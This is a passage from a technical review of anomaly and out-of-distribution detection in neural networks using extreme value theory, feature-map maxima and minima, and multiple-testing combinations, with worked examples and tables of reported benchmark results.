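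Vignotto and Engelke also point out that the smallest distances in a sample should be modeled with a GPD, an objection that applies to OpenMax too. The EVM's Weibull distribution also starts at zero, as if points of other classes could lie arbitrarily close. This is wrong for well-separated classes, but a large κ can approximate a gap by making small distances very unlikely. With λ = 2 and κ = 20, for example, the distribution puts only about one in a million half-distances below 1. The objection to starting at zero therefore weakens the theoretical argument more than the fit.

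Their last objection is that the EVM has no procedure for setting δ to achieve a chosen false-alarm rate. In the letters experiment, Rudd and colleagues calculated δ from the numbers of classes in training and testing. With 15 known classes, the formula gives 0 if the test contains no others and 0.07 if it contains 11 more. In practice, a user wouldn't know how many unknown classes to expect.

### The GPD and GEV classifiers

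Vignotto and Engelke propose two detectors that merge all known classes into one, so the gaps between classes have no special role. Their GPD classifier uses the distances from a new point x₀ to its nearest training points. If ordinary data have a continuous density f around x₀ in p dimensions, the chance that a random ordinary point lies within a small distance r is about

P(D ≤ r) ≈ f(x₀) · V · r^p

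where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The negated distances then have a tail with shape ξ = −1/p. If d₁ ≤ … ≤ d_{k+1} are the smallest distances, the estimate of ξ is

ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(dᵢ/d_{k+1}), with i running from 1 to k

This is minus the Hill estimator applied to 1/d. The Hill estimator suits distances better than logits, because distances have a natural zero.

For example, let p = 2 and k = 4. An ordinary point with nearest distances of 1, 1.4, 1.7, 2 and 2.2 gives ξ̂ = −0.40, fairly close to the theoretical −0.5. Adding 10 to every distance gives −0.06. Vignotto and Engelke prove that ξ̂ tends to zero if a gap separates x₀ from the region where ordinary data can occur.

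The classifier tests two hypotheses in turn. The first is that x₀ lies inside that region, and the classifier rejects it if pξ̂ is too close to zero. The second is that x₀ comes from the same distribution as the training data, which could be false even inside the region. To test it, the classifier estimates the radius of a ball around x₀ that would contain a share 1/n of ordinary data, where n is the number of training points:

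radius = d_{k+1} · k^ξ̂

A large radius means that ordinary data are sparse around the point, so the classifier flags it. In the example, the radii are 1.3 and 11.3, close to the nearest distances of 1 and 11. The second test therefore works much like a smoothed nearest-neighbour score.

To set the thresholds, Vignotto and Engelke treat each training point as if it were new and calculate both statistics from the remaining points. They then choose thresholds that flag at most a share α of the training points, so they set the false-alarm rate by counting points rather than from the fitted tail used to calculate the statistics.

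Their GEV classifier is simpler. It fits a GEV with a negative shape parameter to the negated distances between each training point and its nearest neighbour. It then tests the hypothesis that a new point is ordinary, and rejects that hypothesis if the fitted probability of a nearest-neighbour distance at least as large as the new point's is below α.

Vignotto and Engelke acknowledge that this fit is heuristic, because the theory covers distances from a fixed point and here the point varies. Nearest distances are larger in sparse regions than in dense ones, so the combined distribution is a mixture and need not follow a GEV. Its largest values, which matter most for the threshold, may come mainly from the sparse regions. A GPD fitted to the largest nearest distances would have a firmer theoretical basis.

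### Results on hand-made features

Vignotto and Engelke simulated two-dimensional data to illustrate the problem with isolated classes. The 600 training points came from three normal distributions, and the 800 test points also included a fourth, well-separated class. This class was closer to one known class than the known classes were to each other. The EVM had an AUROC of 85.3, compared with 99.7 for the GPD classifier and 99.9 for the GEV classifier. The simulation shows that the problem can be serious, but not how often it arises in real data.

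Both groups also used a dataset of letter images, each described by 16 hand-designed measurements. In each of 20 trials, 15 letters were the known classes and some or all of the other 11 were anomalies. Rudd and colleagues scored performance with the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. The EVM did about as well as the best earlier method, which uses two support vector machines per class, and better than a nearest-neighbour classifier with calibrated probabilities.

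In Vignotto and Engelke's comparison, the GPD classifier did best and the GEV classifier was competitive with the EVM. All three beat two standard anomaly detectors, the one-class support vector machine and isolation forest. The GEV classifier uses only the nearest distance, so Rudd and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier may have done poorly because of its calibration.

The third test used 21 medical measurements per person to detect thyroid disease. Vignotto and Engelke trained on healthy people and tested on 250 healthy and 250 sick ones. They couldn't use the EVM because it needs at least two known classes.

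| Detector | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| GPD classifier | 93.1 |
| One-class support vector machine | 91.2 |
| GEV classifier | 89.7 |
| Isolation forest | 76.0 |

The GPD classifier's lead over the support vector machine is small. The researchers chose the best of five values of k from the test results, and they also tuned the support vector machine on test data.

### Dimension and scaling

The distances from an input to its nearest training points become more similar as the dimension p rises. The approximation P(D ≤ r) ∝ r^p, where D is the distance to a random training point, implies that the nearest distance is typically about (1/20)^(1/p) times the twentieth nearest. Halving the nearest distance requires 2^p times as many training points.

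| Dimension p | Shape ξ | Nearest distance ÷ twentieth nearest | Increase in data needed to halve the nearest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 4 times |
| 16 | −0.063 | 0.83 | 65,536 times |
| 512 | −0.002 | 0.994 | about 10¹⁵⁴ times |

The GPD classifier's first test becomes fragile in high dimensions. With p = 512, an ordinary point should have ξ̂ near −0.002, which is almost zero. An anomaly whose nearest distances were spread evenly from 10 to 10.5 would have ξ̂ of about −0.024 and pass the test. The second test might still catch it, because the radius would be large.

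Learned feature vectors may vary in far fewer directions than they have entries, so p should be the local dimension of the data, which −1/ξ̂ estimates. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors varied with local dimension across networks and ways of scaling the features.

Scaling determines which points count as near. If one feature runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, the second will dominate Euclidean distance. Differences in vector length can also dominate. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart, but they point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a version of the Mahalanobis distance that scales feature vectors to length one for this reason.

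Rudd and colleagues found that the EVM performed poorly with Euclidean distance on learned features, so they switched to cosine distance. For vectors of length one, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so both rank neighbours in the same order. But the EVM sets its boundary at half the distance to the other class, and halving the cosine distance only divides the Euclidean distance by √2. This puts the boundary 71% of the way to the other class in Euclidean distance. A boundary at a quarter of the cosine distance would be halfway.

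An anomaly may also look normal if it lies close to an unusual training point. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes pulling extreme training features towards the centre, where most of the others lie, before measuring distances.

### Results on learned features

Rudd and colleagues tested the EVM on 4,096 features from AlexNet. They started with 50 known ImageNet classes and added 50 at a time, testing with up to 200 unknown classes at each stage. The EVM was far more accurate than the earlier nearest non-outlier algorithm, which measures distances to class averages. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Weibull fit, because the EVM also used individual points and a different distance. If the researchers used the standard AlexNet, it had already learned from images of the supposedly unknown classes.

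The best tail size was τ = 33,998, about half of the initial training points. Rudd and colleagues argue that boundary points can lie in many more directions in a high-dimensional space. However, the EVM fits a distribution to distances, which are single numbers whatever the dimension of the features, so the objection to OpenMax's very large tails applies here too.

Bisgin and colleagues later tested the EVM on ResNet-50 features in three tasks. Two were the dog-breed tasks on which they had also tested OpenMax, and the third had more varied known classes and related unknown ones. The table compares the EVM with maximum softmax probability (MSP) on the same networks. The last four columns show the share of known images that each method accepts and classifies correctly when it accepts one anomaly in 100 or one in 10.

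| Task | AUROC: EVM (%) | AUROC: MSP (%) | 1 in 100: EVM (%) | 1 in 100: MSP (%) | 1 in 10: EVM (%) | 1 in 10: MSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 91.6 | 88.1 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 58.9 | 55.0 |
| Harder | 82.0 | 77.3 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 45.2 | 44.0 |
| Varied | 81.5 | 80.1 | 18.2 | – | 52.4 | 54.0 |

The EVM had a higher AUROC than maximum softmax probability in all three tasks, but it did little or no better at the stricter threshold in the two dog-breed tasks. In the varied task, every threshold on maximum softmax probability let through more than one anomaly in 100. The maximum logit had a higher AUROC than the EVM in every task.

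Bisgin and colleagues also trained networks to spread their probability evenly over the known classes when shown examples of unfamiliar ones, which made the disagreement between the measures much larger. On the easier task, the EVM's AUROC rose only from 91.6 to 91.9. But with the EVM set to let through one anomaly in 100, the share of known images it accepted and classified correctly fell from 30.7% to 3.1%.

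They multiplied the cosine distances between classes by a factor before fitting, instead of always halving them. The best factor was 0.2 or 0.3 for five of the nine combinations of task and training method. These factors put the boundary 45% or 55% of the way to the other class in Euclidean distance, so the tuning may have partly corrected for halving a cosine distance. The best tail size ranged from 75 to 1,000 with no clear pattern, so a new application would need its own tuning.

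Examples of unfamiliar classes can also help the EVM directly by serving as extra points from other classes. Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023) tested this in *LORD* on learned features with the EVM, a nearest-neighbour classifier and four other methods. Performance across the methods improved by up to 30% when the test included the same unfamiliar classes, but generally by less when all the unknown classes were new.

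### Better ranking and better thresholds

A fitted tail can improve a detector by ranking anomalies and ordinary inputs more accurately, or by helping the user choose a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. As with PostMax, a strictly increasing transformation of a single score can't change the ranking or the AUROC.

The GEV classifier's fitted probability always falls as the nearest distance rises, so it ranks inputs exactly as plain nearest distance does, and the GEV fit can affect only the threshold. The classifier's AUROCs of 99.9 on the simulated data and 89.7 on the thyroid data are therefore also those of plain nearest distance.

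The EVM can change the ranking because λ and κ differ between training points. If all points share the same κ and the values of λ are fixed, the input with the smallest d/λ gets the highest Ψ, whatever κ is. Rudd and colleagues report very poor results on the letters when they set κ to 1 or 2 for all points. A mismatched threshold may be partly responsible, since at δ = 0.07 a point with κ = 4 accepts inputs up to 1.3λ away, but one with κ = 1 accepts them up to 2.6λ away.

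Fitting each class separately can also improve the ranking without extreme value theory. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared GHOST, which uses each class's means and standard deviations, with other scores on a large ImageNet network. They measured the area under a curve that plots correctly classified known images against accepted anomalies. The area was 0.84 for GHOST, 0.78 for maximum softmax probability and 0.68 for NNGuide, which uses nearest neighbours. An increasing transformation of the softmax score could not have produced GHOST's gain over softmax, because it would have left the curve unchanged.

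Rounding can change a ranking that should stay the same. With κ = 16, Ψ is so close to 1 at distances below a third of λ that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. These inputs then tie, so no threshold can separate them. Using the logarithm of Ψ, −(d/λ)^κ, avoids these ties.

A user can also set a threshold without fitting a tail. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) calculates the k-th-nearest-neighbour score for every reference point and sets the threshold at the distance that a chosen share α of these scores exceed.

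Vignotto and Engelke set their thresholds on the training points. With learned features, this could raise too many false alarms, because the network has adapted to its training images. Hand-made features avoid this problem. Bisgin and colleagues suggest fitting the EVM and OpenMax to held-out images.

The threshold also depends on the number of reference points, because nearest distances shrink as points are added. Doubling their number multiplies a typical nearest distance by 0.71 in two dimensions and by 0.96 in 16. *PRIVET* notes that the parameters of a distribution fitted to nearest distances must be rescaled when the size of the reference set changes.

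A fitted tail is most useful when the false-alarm rate is too low to estimate by counting false alarms. Vignotto and Engelke show decision boundaries for false-alarm rates of 1% and 10%, which are too high to test this advantage.

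## Experiments with the maxima and minima of feature maps

A detector that checks hundreds of channels at once needs a very low false-alarm rate in each channel, often too low to estimate by counting false alarms. It is therefore reasonable to estimate the rate from a distribution fitted to the tail of the feature-map maxima or minima.

Studies that fit an extreme value distribution to the global maximum or minimum of each feature map are rare, if any exist. The survey *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024) describes fits to distances, recognition scores and reconstruction errors. SPADE, by Labreuche, Cohen and Sebag, comes closer by fitting a GEV model to the training data in a classifier's latent space (its internal features). *EAGLE* (2026), which addresses industrial defect detection, also draws on extreme value theory's theorem for maxima. *Mitigating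 Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* measures extremes in the penultimate layer, where pooling has usually reduced each map to one number.

Most experiments on feature-map extremes do not use an extreme value model, so they can show whether extremes help to detect anomalies, but not whether a GEV or GPD describes those extremes well.

### How a detector with fitted tails would work

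The analyst first runs the network on ordinary images held back from training and records each channel's maximum and minimum for every image. These values are measured before the activation function because ReLU would set negative minima to zero. With 10,000 images and 512 channels, this produces 1,024 lists of 10,000 numbers. The theorem for excesses applies to each list if the images are independent.

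An anomaly may activate a channel too weakly or too strongly, so the analyst sets one threshold at the top 5% of each list and another at the bottom 5%. Separate GPDs describe how far values rise above the upper threshold and how far they fall below the lower one.

Suppose the upper threshold for one channel's maxima is 8, with σ = 1 and ξ = 0, and the lower threshold is 3, with σ = 0.5 and ξ = −0.2. A new input with a maximum of 12 has an upper tail probability of 0.05 × e^(−4) = 0.0009. An input with a maximum of 1.5 has a lower tail probability of

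0.05 × (1 − 0.2 × 1.5/0.5)⁵ = 0.0005

Doubling the smaller of an input's two tail probabilities gives a two-sided p-value, the probability that an ordinary input is at least this extreme in either direction.

The lower tail in this example ends at 3 − 0.5/0.2 = 0.5, so a maximum of 0.4 gets a p-value of exactly zero. Some methods of combining channels take logarithms of the p-values, so a zero in this one channel would determine the result. To prevent this, the analyst can set a minimum p-value or constrain the fitted shape parameter to be non-negative.

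The detector then combines the p-values from all channels into one score. The fitted tails put channels with different ranges on a common scale, which affects how much each channel contributes to the score. They can therefore change how the detector ranks inputs, which a tail fitted to a single nearest-neighbour distance could not do.

### Testing 512 channels at once

The simplest way to combine channels is to raise an alarm if any p-value falls below a cutoff. With 512 independent channels and a cutoff of 0.001, the share of ordinary inputs that trigger an alarm is

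1 − 0.999⁵¹² = 0.40

Keeping this share to 5% requires a cutoff of about 0.0001. Among 10,000 calibration images, on average only one is that extreme in a given channel, and there is a 37% chance that none is. Testing both tails of the maxima and the minima requires 2,048 tests, which lowers the cutoff for each to about 0.000025, or one image in 40,000.

A p-value obtained by counting calibration images cannot be arbitrarily small. If r of n images are at least as extreme as the new input, the usual estimate is (r + 1)/(n + 1), which is never below 1/(n + 1). The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 10,000 images and 512 one-sided tests, the corrected value is at least 512/10,001 ≈ 0.051, so a detector with a 5% cutoff would never flag an input as anomalous.

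A GPD avoids this limit because it uses all the values in the tail. A threshold at the top 5% gives 500 excesses. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* suggests that keeping the top 1% is often reasonable, which would leave 100. The fit then extrapolates to the required probability. With the 5% threshold, σ = 1 and ξ = 0, the point with a tail probability of 0.0001 is log(0.05/0.0001) = 6.2 above the threshold.

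But the extrapolation magnifies errors in ξ. With 500 excesses, the margin of error for ξ is about ±0.09. If the true value is zero and the analyst estimates −0.09, the cutoff is 4.8 above the threshold instead of 6.2, and the channel raises 4.3 times as many false alarms as intended. With an estimate of +0.09, it raises about an eighth of the intended number. An equal mix of such channels would still average 2.2 times the intended rate. The analyst should therefore use the fitted tails to score each channel, but set the final alarm threshold by counting false alarms on separate ordinary images. A few hundred images are enough to estimate a 5% rate for the combined score.

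### Combining weak and strong evidence

An alarm based only on the smallest p-value ignores moderate evidence spread over many channels. Two classical tests use more of the information. The Simes test sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and takes the smallest value of

m · p₍ᵢ₎ / i

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest. The Fisher test adds up −2 log p over all channels. If the channels are independent, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom on ordinary inputs.

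The table gives the combined p-value for two invented inputs to a network with four independent channels.

| p-values of the channels | Simes | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Simes is more sensitive to one very unusual channel, while Fisher is more sensitive to several mildly unusual ones. Simes also partly overcomes the limit on how small counted p-values can be. With 500 calibration images and 512 channels, the Bonferroni result cannot fall below 1, but the Simes result falls below 0.05 if, for example, 21 channels are each more extreme than in every calibration image.

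### What correlated channels change

The calculations so far assume independent channels, but channels in a real network often respond to the same parts of an image. Suppose the 512 channels consist of 64 groups of eight identical ones. A cutoff of 0.001 then triggers an alarm on 1 − 0.999⁶⁴ = 6% of ordinary inputs instead of 40%. The stricter cutoff of 0.0001 gives only 0.6%, so it would miss anomalies unnecessarily. Correlation therefore reduces the need to extrapolate, since a 5% rate requires a cutoff of 0.0008, and about eight of the 10,000 calibration images would fall beyond that in each channel.

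The size of this effect depends on how often channels are extreme together, which ordinary correlation measures poorly. For two normal variables with any correlation below 1, the chance that one exceeds a high threshold given that the other does falls towards zero as the threshold rises. Multivariate extreme value theory models joint extremes directly. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) reviews anomaly detectors based on this theory separately from those that use one variable at a time.

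Fisher's test can also err in the other direction, flagging too many ordinary inputs when the p-values are positively correlated. With ten independent p-values, the 5% cutoff for the sum is 31.4. If the ten are identical, the sum exceeds that cutoff on 21% of ordinary inputs, and the correct cutoff is 59.9. The analyst can estimate the correct cutoff by computing the sum on held-out ordinary images, but with a higher cutoff, it takes stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

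### A tested version without fitted tails

*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector much like this one, called MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), that uses empirical p-values instead of fitted tails. MaSF uses the global maximum of every channel in all the convolutional and fully connected layers, but not the minimum.

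For a new input, MaSF compares each channel's maximum with that channel's maxima on training images from the predicted class and computes a two-sided p-value. It combines the channel p-values within each layer using the Simes test, then combines the resulting layer p-values using Fisher's method. The researchers chose two-sided p-values after plotting the maxima of selected channels in a ResNet-34. For a given class, the maxima had a distribution with a single peak, and the maxima for images of other classes could fall on either side of it.

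In the full procedure, MaSF compares the combined score with scores from held-out images of the predicted class. Haroush and colleagues proved that this controls false alarms however the channels depend on each other, but the classifier's mistakes weaken the guarantee. If the classifier is right 95% of the time and the cutoff is 5%, the bound on false alarms is

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 9.75%

Testing the input against every class and keeping the largest p-value restores the 5% bound. An anomaly then triggers an alarm only if it looks unusual for every class. In a check with 800 held-out images per class for calibration and 200 for testing, the p-values were distributed as the theory predicts.

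For the main comparison, the researchers took their distributions from the training images alone and set every detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary test images. They used a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or images of house numbers. The anomalies came from the other datasets and from resized photographs. MaSF detected 96.4% of anomalies on average, compared with 94.9% for the Gram detector described below, 86.1% for a Mahalanobis detector and 46.7% for maximum softmax probability.

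They also varied how MaSF summarises and combines the channels. The last two columns show the percentage of anomalies caught.

| Test across channels | Test across layers | Maximum of each map | Mean of each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3 | 89.8 |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3 | 87.9 |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1 | 80.1 |

Maxima did better than means by at least five points in every row. Since the last two columns differ only in which of the two was used, this is the clearest evidence that a map's maximum carries information that its mean does not.

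The better results with Simes across channels could mean that only a few channels react to an anomaly or that the channels are strongly correlated. Another experiment suggests correlation, because when Haroush and colleagues kept a random tenth of the channels, the average fell only from 96.4% to 95.2%. If the evidence were confined to a few channels, discarding nine-tenths of them would usually have removed it. Layers matter more, since the best version that used a single layer near the output caught only 64.7%.

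MaSF did worse than maximum softmax probability on near anomalies, where CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes and CIFAR-100 the anomalies, or the reverse. The researchers suggest this is because early layers respond to basic features that near anomalies share with the training data. Giving the final layer more weight improved these results, up to a point.

The other weakness is that p-values computed by counting have a lower limit. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, putting a heavy weight on the final layer reduced the share of anomalies caught to zero. Haroush and colleagues explain that both ordinary and anomalous images received the lowest possible p-value at that layer, so no threshold could separate them at a 5% false-alarm rate. A GPD could break such ties by distinguishing values just beyond the calibration data from those far beyond it. They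 did not test one, so it is unknown whether its estimates would be accurate enough to help.

### Extremes of whole layers

Berglind and colleagues' detectors use far fewer numbers because they keep only one maximum and one minimum per layer. One version computes the Mahalanobis distance of these values from their averages over the training images. It adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which makes its inverse more stable.

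The other version trains a logistic regression to separate images the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. The training data include rotated, blurred, noisy and blended images, which stand in for anomalies. Each extreme enters the regression as two numbers, its distance above the ordinary average and its distance below it, one of which is always zero. The regression can therefore weight activations that are too strong differently from those that are too weak.

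On a ResNet-34, the Mahalanobis version had an average FPR95 of 3.5%, compared with 7.1% for the Gram detector. On a DenseNet, the logistic version did best, with an average of 3.6%, compared with 6.9% for the Gram detector. These averages leave out the tests that pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. In one of those tests, which used the DenseNet with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of 43.1, worse than random guessing.

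Berglind and colleagues also replaced the extremes with other summaries of each layer. The AUROCs below are for the Mahalanobis version on the ResNet-34.

| Summary of each layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 99.70 | 98.42 |
| Minimum only | 99.63 | 98.17 |
| Maximum only | 99.59 | 97.40 |
| Sum | 97.67 | 92.20 |

Minima worked as well as maxima here, or slightly better, which supports measuring them before the activation function. Using both was only slightly better than using one, so the two probably carry much the same information about these anomalies.

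The results were weaker on the OpenOOD benchmark, where Rajasekaran and colleagues tested the layer extremes with a regularised Mahalanobis distance. They also combined the extremes with nearest-neighbour distance by adding the two scores together.

| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram detector | 66.54 | 88.78 | 51.36 | 70.14 | 68.27 | 93.96 |
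| Layer extremes | 84.77 | 90.50 | 70.82 | 79.47 | 62.77 | 88.18 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 | 92.96 | 80.18 | 82.40 | 80.81 | 98.01 |
| Extremes and nearest neighbour | 91.13 | 94.64 | 78.76 | 85.86 | 81.38 | 98.44 |

(The ImageNet columns come from the first version of OpenOOD, so they are not comparable with the version 1.5 figures given earlier.)

Layer extremes did worse than nearest-neighbour distance in every column, especially on near anomalies, but adding them to nearest-neighbour distance improved five of the six results. The gain was largest on some far anomalies. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, layer extremes had an AUROC of 99.67 on house numbers, compared with 92.67 for nearest-neighbour distance. On handwritten digits, layer extremes had 79.81 and nearest-neighbour distance had 94.26, so not every far anomaly produces unusual extremes.

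### Boxes and ranges

A simpler use of extremes is to record the range of each activation and flag anything outside it. The box monitor that Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling proposed in 2020 groups the training inputs of each class into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, with sides set by the smallest and largest activations of each unit. It raises an alarm if a new input lies outside all the boxes for its predicted class.

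Multiple testing also raises the false-alarm rate of boxes. If a new ordinary value and n training values come from the same continuous distribution, the new value falls outside the training range with probability 2/(n + 1). For a single box over 512 independent units, about 18% of ordinary inputs would fall outside the range of at least one unit with 5,000 training inputs, and 87% would with 500. Correlation between units reduces these figures, but a monitor on a wide layer may still need larger boxes or some tolerance for small violations. A plain box also doesn't distinguish between values just outside the range and values far beyond it.

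*Using Anomaly Feature Vectors* (2021), a paper on detecting images that an attacker has altered, uses narrower ranges. It computes 25 statistics from the inputs to each layer and flags any outside the 10th to 90th percentile of ordinary values. An ordinary layer input gets five flags on average, so a single flag is no reason for an alarm. The paper uses the flags as extra features for detection.

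### Bounds on Gram matrices

The Gram detector, which Sastry and Oore published in 2020, measures how far a value lies outside its range. For each pair of channels in a layer, the Gram matrix contains the sum, over all positions, of the product of their activations. If one channel has the values 1, 0 and 2 at three positions and another has 0, 3 and 1, the entry for the pair is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. The entries for each channel with itself are 5 and 10, so adding up each row gives 7 for the first channel and 12 for the second.

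According to Haroush and colleagues, the method records the minimum and maximum of these numbers over the training images of each class. A new value inside this range has a deviation of zero. A value above the maximum has a deviation of (value − maximum)/|maximum|, and one below the minimum has a deviation of (minimum − value)/|minimum|. If the training range for the first channel is 2 to 5, a value of 7 contributes 2/5 = 0.4. The detector adds up the deviations within each layer, divides each sum by its average on ordinary images, and adds the results across layers. It repeats the calculation with several powers.

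The deviation rule measures distance relative to the size of the bound, so a channel whose minimum is close to zero can produce a misleadingly large deviation. With a minimum of 0.01, a value of −0.49 has a deviation of 50, even if the channel's ordinary values vary by several units. A GPD would measure the distance relative to its fitted scale σ instead.

Haroush and colleagues tested which components of the method mattered. They used the 5th and 95th percentiles as bounds instead of the minimum and maximum, and combined layers with Fisher's test. The table gives the average percentage of anomalies detected on their benchmark.

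| Value for each channel | Deviation from a range | Anomalies caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Row sum of the Gram matrix | No | 54.6 |
| Row sum of the Gram matrix | Yes | 89.3 |
| Global maximum | Yes | 91.7 |

Comparing each channel with its ordinary range made a far larger difference than using the Gram matrix. Replacing the matrix with a simple maximum improved the average slightly, though not in every test. The Gram matrix is also slow to compute. In a timing test on MobileNet-V2, a small image classifier, the Gram statistics took 394 milliseconds per image. The MaSF statistics took 12 milliseconds, about as long as running the network itself.

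MaSF also uses global maxima but caught 96.4%. This suggests that p-values put channels on a common scale better than relative deviations do. The comparison is not exact, since MaSF combines channels with the Simes test, while the version in the table adds them up.

### Clipping large activations

ReAct, a method from 2021, caps extreme activations before computing an anomaly score, rather than using them as evidence of an anomaly. After pooling, it replaces every activation h in the penultimate layer with min(h, c), where c is a constant chosen on validation data. The network then computes its logits as usual, and the detector computes the energy score from them.

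Suppose a class gives each of four features a weight of 1. An ordinary input has feature values of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and an anomaly has 0, 0, 0 and 9. Their logits are 8 and 9, so the anomaly looks more familiar. Capping each feature at c = 3 leaves the ordinary input's logit at 8 and lowers the anomaly's to 3.

Clipping helps only if a few very large activations cause the anomalies' high logits. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested ReAct and the plain energy score on several networks. The figures are FPR95 percentages for far anomalies, averaged over five or six test sets.

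| Training data and network | Energy | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 59.14 | 34.64 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 78.48 | 59.40 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 50.31 | 51.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 35.61 | 30.14 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 22.44 | 28.06 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 68.77 | 47.38 |

The large gain from clipping on ResNet-50 suggests that unusually large activations are a common cause of overconfidence in that network. But clipping slightly increased errors on ConvNeXt-B, a more recent design. It helped Wide-ResNet on one dataset and hurt it on the other, so the effect depends on both the network and the training data.

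Berglind and colleagues compared ReAct with their layer extremes on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage of anomalies each method caught while accepting 95% of ordinary images.

| Anomalies | ReAct | Layer extremes, logistic | Layer extremes, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (Places) | 66.6 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 80.5 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Textures | 54.3 | 64.8 | 71.0 |
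| Gaussian noise | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |

ReAct missed all the noise images, all of which layer extremes caught. It did much better on scenes and on plants and animals, which look more like ordinary photographs. Extremes collected throughout the network seem best at detecting unusual image statistics, such as those of textures and noise. Clipping in the last layer corrects overconfident classifications, and a detector could in principle use both methods.

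### Maxima in place of means

DAVIS, by Hassan and colleagues, replaces the mean of each of the last feature maps with its maximum, or with the mean plus a constant γ times the standard deviation. It then passes these new features to an existing detector. The classifier still uses the original means, so its accuracy does not change.

The researchers found that the mean, maximum and standard deviation of most channels were higher on ordinary images than on anomalies, and that the gap was larger for maxima than for means. ReAct, by contrast, assumes that anomalies often cause abnormally large activations. An anomaly can fit both descriptions if it activates most channels weakly and a few very strongly. Averages over a whole test set would hide the few strong activations. A detector that checks both tails of each channel could use both effects.

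The detection results are better evidence than the size of the gap, because a larger gap does not by itself mean better detection. If the maximum of every map were five times its mean, the gap would be five times as large, but a channel's maximum would still rank the images in the same order as its mean. The researchers' proof that a larger gap in the features produces a larger gap in the logits has the same limitation, because it does not account for how much the values vary within each group.

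The table shows FPR95 averaged over far anomalies. The DICE detector keeps only the most important weights in the final layer, and SCALE and nearest-neighbour distance work as before.

| Training data and network | Detector | Means | Maxima | Mean plus γ standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | DICE | 30.92 | 10.46 | 13.49 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | DICE | 56.90 | 33.38 | 36.19 |
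| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SCALE | 24.76 | 25.12 | 22.80 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | SCALE | 98.68 | 55.64 | 46.99 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | Nearest neighbour | 69.14 | 66.67 | 37.17 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | Nearest neighbour | 67.21 | 80.67 | 39.43 |

On the CIFAR datasets, maxima reduced DICE's errors by 41% to 66%. Results were mixed on ImageNet, and the maxima did clearly worse than the means with ConvNeXt-B. The version with the standard deviation improved on the means in every row.

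This version behaves like a smoothed maximum. The largest of 49 independent normal values is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above their mean, and Hassan and colleagues set γ to 3 for the CIFAR networks and 2 for the newer ImageNet ones. Unlike the maximum, which depends on one position in the map, the standard deviation uses every position, so the smoothed version may be more reliable on networks where single activations are erratic. For a detector based on tail probabilities, it would be worth fitting the tails of both the maximum and the smoothed version.

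### Which channels are largest

A detector can also use only the positions of the largest activations and ignore their size. In *Finding the Unknown*, Schultheiss, Käding and colleagues (2017) describe each class by the K features with the highest average activation. They call this set an "extreme value signature", although they don't fit a distribution to the tail. A new input's novelty score is the share of its K largest features that are missing from the signature of the best-matching class. For example, if K = 3, that signature contains features 2, 5 and 9, and the input's largest features are 2, 5 and 7, the score is 1/3.

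They tested the method on ImageNet classes with features from an AlexNet trained only on scenes, so its training data included neither the known nor the unknown classes. They ran each method with its best settings. The table gives the AUROC for equal numbers of known and unknown classes.

| Method | 10 known, 10 unknown | 50 known, 50 unknown | 500 known, 500 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the K largest features | 71.72 | 63.05 | 54.56 |
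| Sum of the K largest features | 71.60 | 62.33 | – |
| Distance to the nearest class average | 71.70 | 62.45 | 53.99 |

The positions alone did as well as the other two methods or slightly better, but with 500 known classes neither method tested was much better than chance. Schultheiss and colleagues conclude that the sizes of activations can be ignored when their order is known. Their test supports this only for sizes summed across features. It did not compare each feature with its own usual range, the step that made the largest difference in the Gram experiments.

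## Observations from data streams and language models

The detectors described so far compare one image at a time with a fixed set of ordinary inputs. A monitor on a machine or computer network instead receives a continuous stream of values. Its operator wants an alarm threshold that has a known false-alarm rate and stays accurate as data accumulate.

### How SPOT sets an alarm level

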